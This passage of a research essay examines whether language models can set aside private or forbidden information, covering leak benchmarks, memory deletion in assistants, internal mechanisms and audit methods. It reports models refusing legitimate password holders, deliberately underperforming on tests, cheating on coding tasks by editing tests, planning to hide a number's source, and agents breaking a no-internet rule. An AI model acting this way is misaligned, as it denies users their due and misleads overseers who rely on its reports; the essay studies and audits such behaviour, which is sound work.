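| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 95% | 40% | 96% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 94% | 93% | 15% | 90% |
| Llama-3 8B | 99% | 58% | 51% | 73% |

Without pressure, the commercial models almost never revealed private information, and nearly all their mistakes were refusals to people with the right password. For example, GPT-4o refused a user who wrote "I believe my access phrase is right" and then gave the correct phrase, even though the prompt included an example of the correct answer to such a request.

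Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight models revealed far more information, while GPT-4o and o4-mini refused most of the people they were supposed to help. It is debatable whether those refusals were mistakes, because someone who has the password has no reason to add a paragraph saying that no password is needed.

Reasoning made little difference. When Sam and colleagues turned it on for Qwen-3 14B, the rate of correct telling rose from 88.6% to 91.6%, but Qwen-3 8B became more likely to leak the password. Secrets could also leak through the reasoning itself. When a user who had forgotten the password asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a secret campfire story, its answer revealed nothing, but the summary of its reasoning contained both the story's title and the password. Some products show users this summary.

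### Deciding what to share

Most private facts aren't protected by a password, so an assistant has to judge who should know them. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten users with about 147 personal facts each, covering subjects such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. They put all of a user's facts in the prompt, in the format ChatGPT used for saved memories, and had models write messages such as a loan application or a note to a landlord.

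A typical message needed about 7 of the facts, and about 84 were inappropriate to include. GPT-5 sorted the facts while playing people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers scored only those on which all three agreed.

| Model | Facts ever leaked | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
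| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The two columns measure different things. A fact counts as leaked if it appeared even once where it didn't belong, across five attempts at each of a user's tasks. The last column is an average over messages.

Rare slips add up quickly. If a fact has probability p of slipping into any one message, and the messages are independent, the probability that it slips out at least once in n messages is

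1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of leaking private information on each task, and the tasks are independent, it has a 63% chance of leaking at least once in 100 tasks. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of a user's private facts after one task and 9.6% after 40, or about 14 of a typical user's 147 facts. With five attempts at each task, the share leaked after 40 tasks rose to 25%, because GPT-5 leaked different facts on each attempt.

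Some of the leaks were hard to explain as attempts to help. One message telling an employer's benefits office about a divorce included the court's case number, and an application for a personal loan mentioned that the applicant's weight had fallen from 102 to 85 kilograms. The blood-pressure dose in the letter to a financial aid office also comes from this test. More often, models shared too much detail about the right subject. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, but at some point also gave it 14% of the financial facts it didn't need.

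Every model also left out more than 40% of what the recipients needed. The scoring exaggerates this somewhat, because a message had to state a fact's entire value, so a rounded salary would probably count as missing. But omissions can do more harm than leaks, for example if a message to an emergency room leaves out a medicine the patient takes. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that work for several users at once, therefore counts a run as a failure if the agent leaks a private fact or omits a needed one.

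GPT-4o leaked the least but also included the fewest needed facts, which suggests a tradeoff between preventing leaks and being useful. The tradeoff isn't strict, because GPT-5 leaked less than o3, Gemini, Llama and Mistral and included more of the needed facts than any of them.

None of these leaks broke an instruction. The prompt said that the memories "should be considered" in writing the message and didn't mention privacy. Mireshghallah and colleagues then told GPT-5 to include only necessary information or, in a stricter version, to put privacy above everything else. It leaked less but also left out more of what the recipients needed. When the prompt instead stressed getting the task done, GPT-5 leaked more but left out less. The researchers conclude that the cautious prompts made GPT-5 write less, without making it better at choosing what to include.

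Reasoning helped more here than it did with passwords. The reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B leaked less than the ordinary version and included almost as many of the needed facts. Deciding whether a loan officer needs to know about someone's diet may benefit more from reasoning than checking a password does.

Training can also change the leak rate a lot. In *It Takes Two* (2026), it cut a small model's leak rate from about 26% to under 5% on the same test. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that training a model to be more helpful can make it volunteer private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

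*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided the test because many of its facts make sense only together, and many lack labels in the published version. Some of those gaps are deliberate, since the researchers who built the test left out every fact on which the three attitudes to privacy disagreed.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested commercial products in June and July 2026. They created two fictional users with about 83 personal facts each and had them chat with free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. Only Gemini would send emails on its own. In 32% of attempts, it emailed the targeted fact to someone else, although the fact appeared nowhere in the current conversation. It leaked 59 of the facts at least once, including a miscarriage and heavy drinking. It protected identifiers such as identity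 numbers much better, leaking about 10% of them. The prompts were designed to draw out what Gemini remembered, so ordinary requests would presumably leak less.

### Influence without disclosure

An assistant can also embarrass its user by raising a sensitive subject when nothing in the conversation calls for it. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) tests for this by comparing a model's replies to the same prompts with and without the memory that contains the sensitive fact. That comparison is close to the definition of non-use, but HUSH-Bench checks only whether the sensitive fact comes up.

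Subtler effects are easier to see in Holtzman and West's experiment, in which models wrote stories while keeping a word secret. None of the stories contained the word, so all of them would pass the exact-word search used in PasswordEval. Holtzman and West instead had each model read its own stories and play two guessing games.

In one game, the model had up to 20 guesses to name the secret. In the other, it saw two stories and a word, and tried to pick the story whose writer had that word as its secret. The other story came from a writer with a different secret or none. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table covers the five main models and 15 words, including "umbrella" and "invoice".

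| Model | Right, against a different secret | Right, against no secret | Secrets named, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 71% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 80% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 70% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 74% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 42% | 1 |

Telling the models to keep the word secret helped most of them hide it. When Holtzman and West gave the models the word without asking for secrecy, the guesser picked the right story at least 97% of the time for every model except Opus. Asking for secrecy lowered that rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet. It made no difference for Opus, which stayed at 78%.

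When the writers had to avoid every theme connected with the secret, the guesser scored far lower on most models' stories. Its accuracy on GPT-5.4's stories fell from 99% to 42%, the closest of any model to the 50% expected by chance, though a score below chance is still a sign that the secret leaked. But when Holtzman and West told the guesser to look for topics the writer seemed to be avoiding, its accuracy on Opus's stories rose from 25% to 60%.

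Secrets leaked more when they were in the user's message than in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. DeepSeek's stories gave the secret away 94% of the time when it was in the user's message. This is discouraging because users mostly reveal private information in their own messages.

Leakage also depends on the kind of writing. In five-paragraph essays on a topic of the model's choice, only Llama clearly leaked. Letters and work emails leave less room for invention than stories do, so models may leak less in them too. Holtzman and West caution that real confidential information is more complicated than a single word.

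For short jokes, the guesser's accuracy was between 46% and 55%, close to chance. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, and a guesser can't tell identical jokes apart. When Opus had no secret, it told a joke about a library all 15 times. Someone who knew this could infer from the atom joke that Opus was hiding something, but not what. The secret may not have caused the difference, though, because only the prompt without a secret described the model as a creative writer.

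Holtzman and West told models to focus on a second word to help them avoid the secret one. This worked surprisingly well for Llama. The guesser's accuracy on the secret word fell to 51%, while it could detect the second word 71% of the time. This method could protect a secret from readers, but it doesn't stop the model from using the secret, because the secret's presence still changes the story.

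These experiments use words that hardly matter to anyone. A user's depression is more relevant to how an assistant should treat them. Race and gender also seemed to matter in the loan and hiring decisions that models made after being told to ignore them. Tests that use stories can't show how much an assistant would soften its criticism for a depressed user.

### "Forget what I told you"

If a user tells an assistant to forget something, both the information and the request remain in the context for every later reply in that conversation, so the request is only an instruction to ignore the information.

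Saved memory, the notes an assistant keeps about its user, shapes later conversations. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites an analysis of 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. The memories of about 35% of the users included health information.

The same fact may also be in old chats, uploaded files and the company's logs, and deleting one copy often leaves the others. The table shows what remains after various requests, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* and *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

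| What the user does | What remains |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT: selects "Don't mention this again" | The chat, file or email the fact came from |
| ChatGPT: deletes a saved memory | Mentions in old chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT: deletes a chat | Saved memories and files from it, and the chat itself for up to 30 days or sometimes longer |
| Claude: asks it to forget | The current conversation, since the change applies from the next one |
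| Claude: pauses memory | All existing memories, which Claude stops using |
| Claude: deletes a chat | Memories made from it, and the chat itself for up to 30 days |
| Gemini: deletes a chat | Any copy that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |

OpenAI says only that ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option "reduces" future references to a fact. To remove the fact fully, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it, and any other source that contains it.

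Not all of these copies affect the assistant's work. A log kept for engineers is a privacy concern, but it can't influence a reply unless the model can access it. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account. But an old chat that the assistant can search may bring a deleted memory back into the context.

Jarin and colleagues tested whether deletion works in practice. They first deleted the chats but kept the saved memory, and asked about each fact directly. They then deleted both, waited 48 hours and asked again. These are the shares of answers that revealed the fact:

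| Assistant | Saved memory kept | Everything deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% | 27% |
| Copilot | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 10% | 0.6% |

Replika still revealed 13% after deletion. The results also depended on how the assistant had learned the facts. When the fictional users had pasted in documents containing phrases like "remember this", deletion reduced Copilot's rate from 33% to 2% but Gemini's only from 21% to 8%.

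Some of the correct answers could be guesses, since a fact such as relationship status has few possible values, but ChatGPT also recalled a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa, which are much harder to guess. The test doesn't show that the facts stay available permanently, because 48 hours is much shorter than the 30 days OpenAI allows itself to delete a chat.

Users also can't easily check what an assistant has kept. ChatGPT's memory page listed about 40% of the facts, but questions about individual facts showed that it had stored 71%. OpenAI acknowledges that its memory summary can leave things out.

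Someone who wants blunt criticism of a short story has a better chance of getting it in a conversation that never contains the private information. ChatGPT's temporary chats can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting one. According to OpenAI, the user can't change this choice once the conversation begins, and limited safety-related context may still carry over in rare, high-risk situations.

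## Why does forbidden knowledge still affect what models write?

Telling a model to disregard something usually has some effect but rarely works fully. Models told to forecast from an earlier date, or to keep a secret word out of a story, changed what they wrote but still revealed the knowledge. Four explanations are plausible. More than one can be true, but they predict leakage in different places and suggest different remedies.

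| Explanation | Where leakage should be worst | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction acts late, on wording | Answers that depend on the knowledge indirectly | Intervening earlier in the computation |
| Avoiding a thing requires representing it | Anything the instruction names, even if it is useless for the task | Not naming it |
| Training rewards right answers that look compliant | Tasks where the knowledge improves the answer | Rewarding something else |
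| The model can't tell which inclinations come from the forbidden source | Knowledge connected to many other things | Showing the model what an ignorant system would answer |

### Acting late, on wording

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the lists of numbers that represent the text, and the last layer's output becomes a probability for every possible next word. If an instruction takes effect only in the last few layers, it can change the wording of an answer that the knowledge has already shaped.

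Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2025), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, trained small open-weight models to forget on request, which they call in-context knowledge unlearning. The prompt contained a word between two special markers, such as "Paris", and then a question, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The model had to answer "forgot" if the question concerned the marked word. If the marked word was "Japan", it had to answer the question normally. Training minimised this quantity:

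−Σ log P("forgot" | marked word, related question) − Σ log P(correct answer | marked word, unrelated question)

The first sum rewards the model for saying "forgot" when it should, and the second rewards it for still answering everything else. On questions like those in its training, Llama 2 13B said "forgot" every time it should have and answered 80% of the other questions correctly. On a separate set of general-knowledge questions, it said "forgot" 90% of the times it should have and answered 44% of the others correctly.

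Takashiro and colleagues then converted the numbers at each layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appeared inside the model whichever word they had marked, and "forgot" replaced it only at the last layer. They conclude that the models "pretend to forget".

The Eiffel Tower example may be clearer than most. The researchers' summary score counts the layers at which the right answer is the single most likely word. Its averages for two 32-layer models ranged from 0 to 0.42, which, taken literally, is less than one layer. The last layer also can't account for the whole behavior, because training only that layer taught Llama 2 7B to produce the word "forgot" but not when to use it. The model said "forgot" to 99% of the general-knowledge questions it should have refused, but answered only 5% of the others correctly.

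A ban on a word also seems to act late. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a model with 28 layers, Qwen2.5-7B, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The more likely the word was without the ban, the more often the model used it anyway. The fitted curve is

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76p))

where p is the word's probability without the ban. This gives 5% for a word the model would almost never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use.

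Rana then copied the model's internal state from a run without the ban into a run with the ban, one layer at a time, at the point where the answer begins. In the first 18 layers, this changed almost nothing. At the last layer, it raised the banned word's probability by 38 percentage points in cases where the ban had worked.

However, even without a ban, the obvious answer became readable only in the last six layers. So the experiment shows, not very surprisingly, that a ban on a word acts roughly where the model chooses the word. Earlier layers could also have processed the instruction at other points in the text. Neither experiment tested an instruction to ignore a source of information, which might work differently.

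### Representing the thing to avoid it

The instruction "don't mention knives" puts the word "knives" in the model's context. To obey, the model might have to keep the idea of knives available, as Wegner thought people do when they suppress a thought.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers told Claude models to write out a given sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as they wrote. They measured how closely the models' internal states matched the pattern for that word, using the patterns for other unrelated words as a baseline.

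While copying a fixed sentence, every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most models represented it more strongly than the baseline, though in the aquariums example the match for Claude Opus 4.1 was only slightly above zero. Older and less capable models typically showed a larger difference between the two instructions. But in the Claude 3 models the word was still above the baseline at the last layer, where it could affect the output, whereas in Opus 4.1 it had faded by then. Because the models were copying a fixed sentence, the experiment doesn't show that the word would have leaked into their writing.

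In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe things such as an arctic environment, and added instructions such as "Do not mention white bear" to some prompts. The model never named the forbidden thing, but it did name it in 10% of descriptions when the prompt didn't mention it. Even when the model obeyed the ban, a simple classifier could detect the concept in its internal state. The concept was easier to detect than when the prompt didn't mention it, but generally harder to detect than when the prompt asked for it. Some of that signal may reflect the instruction itself, which contains the word.

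The descriptions were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden subject than descriptions written without the instruction, by 0.012 on a similarity scale (95% interval 0.003 to 0.021). When told not to mention self-harm, for instance, models often wrote about safety planning and psychiatric care.

Describing a forbidden thing may affect what a model writes as much as naming it does. Rana recommends leaving out the name because the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model broke the ban, compared with 13% of the cases where it didn't. But Rana didn't test other wordings. Ramnauth and Scassellati forbade any allusion to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and the drift was the same, 0.012.

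A stronger claim is that bans make models more likely to write the forbidden word. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports such a rebound in most of nine open models, but little or none in GPT-OSS-20B. Its main measure compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after a long stretch of other text. A word that has just appeared is often more likely to appear again anyway, so part of the rebound may not be caused by the ban.

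Models are good at avoiding words they are told not to use. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) tested two small models on an Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five related ones. Gemma 3 4B gave a valid description 34% of the time without the list of forbidden words and 91% of the time with it. When given the list, GPT-OSS-20B gave a valid description 72% of the time without reasoning and 97% of the time with reasoning.

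Models also keep avoiding forbidden words when they have other work to do. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) treats formatting instructions as a test of prospective memory, which in people means remembering to do something later. Mittal gave three models instructions such as ending with a set phrase or avoiding certain words, then added a maths problem to the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance fell by 50 percentage points for the set phrase, but no model's compliance fell for forbidden words. Mittal used only six prompts for each type of instruction, so the individual figures are rough.

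Mittal's explanation is that a model can enforce a ban at every word, but has to retain an instruction about the ending until it gets there. The same reasoning may also explain why it is so much easier for a model to avoid disclosing knowledge than to avoid using it. A model can check whether the next word is on a list, but it can't tell from the word itself whether it would have chosen that word without the forbidden knowledge.

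### What training rewards

After learning to predict text, models usually go through reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores their outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A scorer can check whether an answer is right and whether it mentions something forbidden, but usually can't determine what the model would have written without the knowledge. Training on such scores would favour answers that are right and look compliant.

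Li and colleagues offer this explanation for why reasoning models leaked more in forecasts than other models did. The reasoning models' arguments also looked better, with 99.4% passing a check for logical consistency, compared with 96.7% for the other models. The explanation also fits Qian and colleagues' finding that a past date changed what most models claimed to know but not how often they were right.

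This account doesn't easily explain leaks that have no benefit. Hinting at the secret word "violin" doesn't improve a story, yet most of Holtzman and West's writers did it. Reasoning training can't be the main cause of leaked forecasts either, because models without it leaked too. When Li and colleagues gave no cutoff instruction, asking models to reason step by step made their forecasts worse on outcomes they had probably learned and better on outcomes they couldn't know. The researchers infer that models answering directly often just retrieve the outcome, and that writing out an argument disrupts this. If so, the leak begins with ordinary recall, and reinforcement learning may mostly affect how well the written argument hides it.

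### Not knowing where an inclination came from

Suppose a model has to forecast, as if it were January 2023, whether a country will join NATO that year. It may assign a high probability to "yes" because it was trained on text about the politics of 2022 or because it was trained on text about the accession itself. Both kinds of text adjusted the same weights, and the resulting probability doesn't show which kind it came from.

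Another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that models have limited access to such origins. The researchers showed Claude an unrelated sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then filled in its reply with an arbitrary word, such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually said it was an accident. When they repeated the test but added the internal pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the earlier sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect.

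So the model seems to compare a reply with what it had been about to say, and it can't reliably tell when an intention came from outside. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that when researchers told Opus 4.1 they might insert a thought, it detected and named the thought about 20% of the time at the best settings. It never reported one in 100 trials where they had inserted nothing. But inserting thoughts this way is artificial, and knowledge from training may be harder to notice because it is always there.

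A single fact is also hard to separate from related knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model trained to forget a fact can often reconstruct it from related facts. For example, training may remove a politician's nationality but leave the fact that the politician sat in a particular country's parliament. A model instructed to ignore the nationality would also have to identify which related facts to ignore.

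This could explain why the cutoff instruction worked far better for business questions than for politics, since an election result affects a lot of later news. But Li and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that models learn major news more thoroughly. Christian and Mazor's experiment gives better support for the first explanation. Models came much closer to unbiased decisions once they saw an answer they couldn't work out for themselves, given by a fresh copy that didn't know the person's race or gender.

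### Cannot or will not

Dietvorst and Simonsohn argued that people often fail to ignore information because they don't want to ignore it. Saying that a model "will not" ignore information can mean that it is able to and would do so under a different instruction or incentive, whether or not the model wants anything. Saying that it "cannot" means that no instruction would get it to ignore the information.

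The evidence is mixed on whether models will not or cannot set aside forbidden knowledge. Strict instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on simple coding problems, which looks like "will not", but those instructions were mostly about actions, such as editing a test. Eliseev and Seleznev's emphatic ban on later knowledge failed to keep it out of economic forecasts, which looks more like "cannot". In Anthropic's aquariums experiment, promising the model a reward for thinking about the word had about the same effect as telling it to, but a promise in a prompt is a weak incentive because the model never receives anything.

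It is hard to believe that models are strictly unable to ignore facts in the prompt. Models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier word a weight. A model that gave a forbidden passage no weight at any layer would write almost exactly as if the passage weren't there. Nothing in the design of these models rules that out, although training may never have produced a model that does it. Knowledge learned in training is different because it isn't in a passage that the model could ignore.

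An experiment could separate the two possibilities by rewarding a model for matching an ignorant one:

1. Save a copy of an open-weight model, then train the original on reports of invented events, such as elections in a fictional country. The copy is now truly ignorant of them.
2. Ask both models to forecast those events, telling the informed one to ignore what it has read.
3. Train the informed model to match the copy's probabilities, while also giving it questions without the instruction, so that it can't succeed by losing the facts.
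4. Test it on other invented events that it has read about but never practised ignoring.

Step 3 would minimise

Σ D( P_copy(answer | question) ‖ P_informed(answer | question, instruction) )

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero only if they are identical. This turns the definition of non-use into a training target.

If the model matched its copy on the new events after a little training, it probably had the ability already, and "will not" would be a better description than "cannot". If it never matched its copy, or did so only on events it had trained on, "cannot" would be the better description. Success after a lot of training would be ambiguous, because the training might have created the ability.

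Researchers have tried parts of this. Takashiro and colleagues trained models to follow a request to forget, and the training carried over to words they had never marked for forgetting. But they rewarded the answer "forgot", which trained the models to withhold knowledge, since a model that had never heard of the Eiffel Tower would have no reason to say it forgot. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* suggests training models on cutoff instructions as future work. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* mentions earlier projects that trained models on dated text, but it did not test such training. None of the three studies rewarded a model for answering like one that lacked the knowledge, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

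### Room for improvement

Partial compliance is evidence against the most pessimistic versions of these explanations, in which instructions affect only wording. If those versions were right, a cutoff date would remove forbidden references from a forecast but leave the probability unchanged. Li and colleagues' cutoff instruction changed the probabilities too, enough to close much of the gap between known and unknown outcomes. Some of that change could come from the model deliberately giving worse answers, as GPT-4o seems to have done with share prices, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean that the model is closer to real ignorance.

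Small changes to the prompt can also make a large difference. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* used multiple-choice questions whose answers would be changed by a later event that the question didn't mention. The late-acting explanation predicts that models will have difficulty with these questions, because there is no forbidden word to catch. The researchers kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that was right as of the cutoff.

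| Model | Cutoff instruction only | Also told to think step by step | Also told to restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 61% | 70% |

The researchers suspect that open-ended reasoning leads models to bring up events after the cutoff and then fall back on the answer they would have given without one. The two recall steps took only a sentence each and no training, so at least some of the failures under the plain instruction weren't due to inability.

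## How could anyone check that the knowledge was not used?

The researchers who added the recall steps could measure the improvement because they had chosen questions whose right answers changed after the cutoff. Someone who has asked for one forecast or one program can't check it this way. They have only the output, perhaps a record of how the model produced it, and perhaps the developer's assurance that the knowledge was not used.

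Several kinds of evidence can help. Most of them can reveal some violations, but few can show that there wasn't one.

### Comparison with an ignorant system

The most direct check, which follows from the definition of non-use, is to run the model many times with the forbidden information and the instruction not to use it, run it many times without the information, and compare the outputs. This can catch effects that nobody expected, because the experimenter doesn't need a theory of how the information might influence the model.

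The experimenter does have to decide what to compare. When Llama-3-8B was deliberately failing a test, for example, its score looked like ignorance but its choice of options did not. One way to avoid relying on a single measure is to train a classifier, a program that sorts outputs into those written with the information and those written without it. Let d be the largest difference between the two versions in the probability of any set of outputs. On an equal mix of outputs, no classifier can be right more often than

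1/2 + d/2

In the lock-code example, the system that chose the right code 40% of the time differed from an ignorant one by 15 percentage points. The best possible classifier, given one answer, would therefore be right 57.5% of the time. Conversely, if a classifier is reliably right 57.5% of the time, the difference must be at least 15 points. A classifier that does no better than chance proves much less, because a better one might succeed.

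When a model has learned information in training, there is usually no otherwise identical model without that information to run for comparison. An older model or a competitor's model may lack the information, but it will also differ in many other ways.

### Planted answers

Publishers of maps and directories have long had a similar problem. Two accurate maps of a town should look alike, so a resemblance doesn't show that one publisher copied the other. Some publishers therefore added false entries, such as streets that didn't exist, which a competitor that did its own survey would not reproduce.

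The best-known legal case involving planted entries is *Feist v. Rural*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its customers. Feist, which published directories covering larger areas, used Rural's listings after Rural refused to license them. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, and four of those were fictitious people whom Rural had added to detect copying. Feist had paid staff to verify the listings, but the fictitious ones were still published. Feist won the case because the court held that copyright doesn't protect facts such as names and telephone numbers. A planted entry can therefore prove where information came from without proving that using it was unlawful.

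To test a model, an experimenter can leave a wrong answer in a file the model must not open, or in a passage it must ignore. A wrong answer in the model's output is better evidence that it used the material than a right one, since a capable model could have worked out the right answer itself. Zhong and colleagues' contradictory tests use this principle. For example, if a faulty test treats 7 as not prime and the model writes a program that does the same, the model almost certainly used the test.

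There are a few ways for this to go wrong:

- The model may reject the planted answer because it is obviously wrong, not because of the instruction. The newer Claude models in Redwood's replication followed wrong hints less than right ones, so a test with wrong answers could make a model look more obedient than it is.
- The model may use everything in the file except the planted answer. If Feist's staff had checked more carefully, they would have removed four listings and kept the other 1,305.
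- The false entry may stop being false. In the 1930s the mapmaker General Drafting invented a place in New York State called Agloe. A shop there later took its name from the map, and when Agloe appeared on a map by Rand McNally, that company could point to the shop.

Planting wrong answers in real work is also risky, because a model that uses one will produce a wrong result.

People can plant text in training data as well. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues added a sentence containing a random number to a model's training text. After training, they ranked all the numbers that could have filled the gap by how probable the model made each one. Their measure, called exposure, is

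exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the planted number)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so if the planted one ranks first, its exposure is about 30. If a model had never seen the number, the chance of an exposure of e or more would be about 1 in 2ᵉ, which is about one in a thousand for an exposure of 10.

Planting invented sentences in a text can provide unusually strong evidence that a model trained on it, but only if the sentences leave a detectable mark on the model. Meeus and colleagues tested this with books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). They could not detect whether a model with 1.3 billion parameters had trained on medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. They could detect longer sentences repeated many more times, though far from perfectly. Developers often remove duplicate text before training, which could remove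 many of the repeats. Even successful detection shows only that the model learned the text, not that the text influenced a particular answer.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose an ignorant model picks the planted option on a four-option test 25% of the time, and a model that has seen it but been told to ignore it picks it 30% of the time. An experimenter who wants to detect this must choose two error rates. A common choice is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference (the 5% level) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). The number of trials needed in each group is then approximately

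n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. Here this gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 trials with the planted answer and 1,250 without it.

| Picked without seeing it | Picked after seeing it | Trials in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 150 |
| 25% | 35% | 325 |
| 25% | 30% | 1,250 |
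| 25% | 26% | 30,000 |
| 2% | 7% | 265 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Planting an answer that a model without the knowledge would rarely give reduces that number. In the last row, the difference is still five points, but the test needs about a fifth as many trials. The trials should also use many different questions, because asking one question 1,250 times measures leakage only on that question.

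A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that there is none. If both groups picked the planted option exactly 25% of the time in 1,250 trials each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still extend about 3.4 percentage points either way.

These numbers are manageable for a developer testing a model, but they don't help much with a single answer. A leaking model picks the planted option 30% of the time and an ignorant one 25%, so a single such pick is only 1.2 times as likely if the model is leaking. Someone who started at even odds should become about 55% confident that it is leaking. Even if they knew that the model leaks at this rate, about five in six of its picks of the planted option would probably have happened without the leak.

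Nobody would list the fictitious people in Rural's phone directory by chance, so finding one of them in Feist's directory was enough to show that Feist had copied that entry. Similarly, an experimenter can sometimes prove that a single output used forbidden information by planting something very improbable in that information. If the planted item doesn't appear, the output may still have used other parts of the information.

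### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

An auditor can easily ask a model whether it used something. An admission can be useful because it often includes something to check, such as a file name. Denials are far less useful, as GPT-5's answers about economic figures showed.

A reasoning trace can show an auditor that a model discussed a forbidden file or planned to hide where a number came from, as the early version of Mythos Preview did. But Li and colleagues' forecasting models leaked even though nearly all their traces looked clean. A trace that mentions the information doesn't prove that the model used it either, because the model may mention it only to set it aside.

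An experimenter can test whether a passage in the trace affected the answer by changing or deleting the passage and having the model continue from there. If the answer changes, it depended on the passage. If the answer stays the same, the information may still have affected it in some way the trace doesn't show.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for patterns associated with the forbidden information, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Such a pattern shows that the model represents the information, but not that the information affected its answer.

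Editing the pattern, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender, is a stronger test, because a change in the model's decisions is good evidence that those decisions depended on the pattern. The edited model approximates a system without the knowledge, which researchers don't otherwise have for comparison. The test works only if researchers know which pattern to edit, and the edit may miss information that the model also stores in another form.

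### An audit of 567 runs

Logs are the best evidence of what an agent looked at. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) give a particularly thorough example in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to write SAT solvers, programs that work out whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The agents wrote solvers for 189 families of formulas, each in three versions, for a total of 567 runs.

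Green and colleagues gave each agent 80% of the formulas in a family and kept the other 20% to score the finished solver. But all the formulas come from a public database, and in early trials with web access the researchers found it almost impossible to stop agents from bringing in information about the withheld ones. For the main experiment, they turned off the search tool and told the agents not to use the internet, but left the network connected in case an agent needed to install software.

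They then checked every run:

1. A script searched the agents' commands for signs of network use, such as download tools and package managers.
2. GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model, read each transcript for evidence of network access, using the script's matches as leads.
3. Luna also read each solver's source code to see whether the agent had included someone else's solver, which the researchers also counted as cheating.
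4. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the evidence on the flagged runs.
5. The researchers read every run that Sol judged to be cheating, and spot-checked several others.

The first audit flagged four suspicious runs from the transcripts and four from the source code, with one run in both groups. Sol and the researchers confirmed all seven. Green and colleagues repeated those runs, and a second audit found nothing wrong with the new ones.

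The 567 runs produced seven violations (1.2%), at most four of which seem to have involved the network. Examining the finished work as well as the log helps, because three runs failed only the source-code check.

The audit could still have missed violations. Models did most of the reading, and they belonged to the same family as the agents, so they may have overlooked the same things as the agents. Spot checks by people help, but they need to cover a fairly large number of runs. If people read 30 randomly chosen runs that the models had passed and found no violations, the true violation rate among such runs could still be as high as about 10% (at 95% confidence).

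A log also doesn't show what a model learned in training. The database contains over twenty years of competition formulas, and some of them could have been in GPT-5.6 Sol's training data. If the information is in neither a complete log nor the training data, the model could not have used it, so the auditor can be confident about a single output without running a thousand trials.

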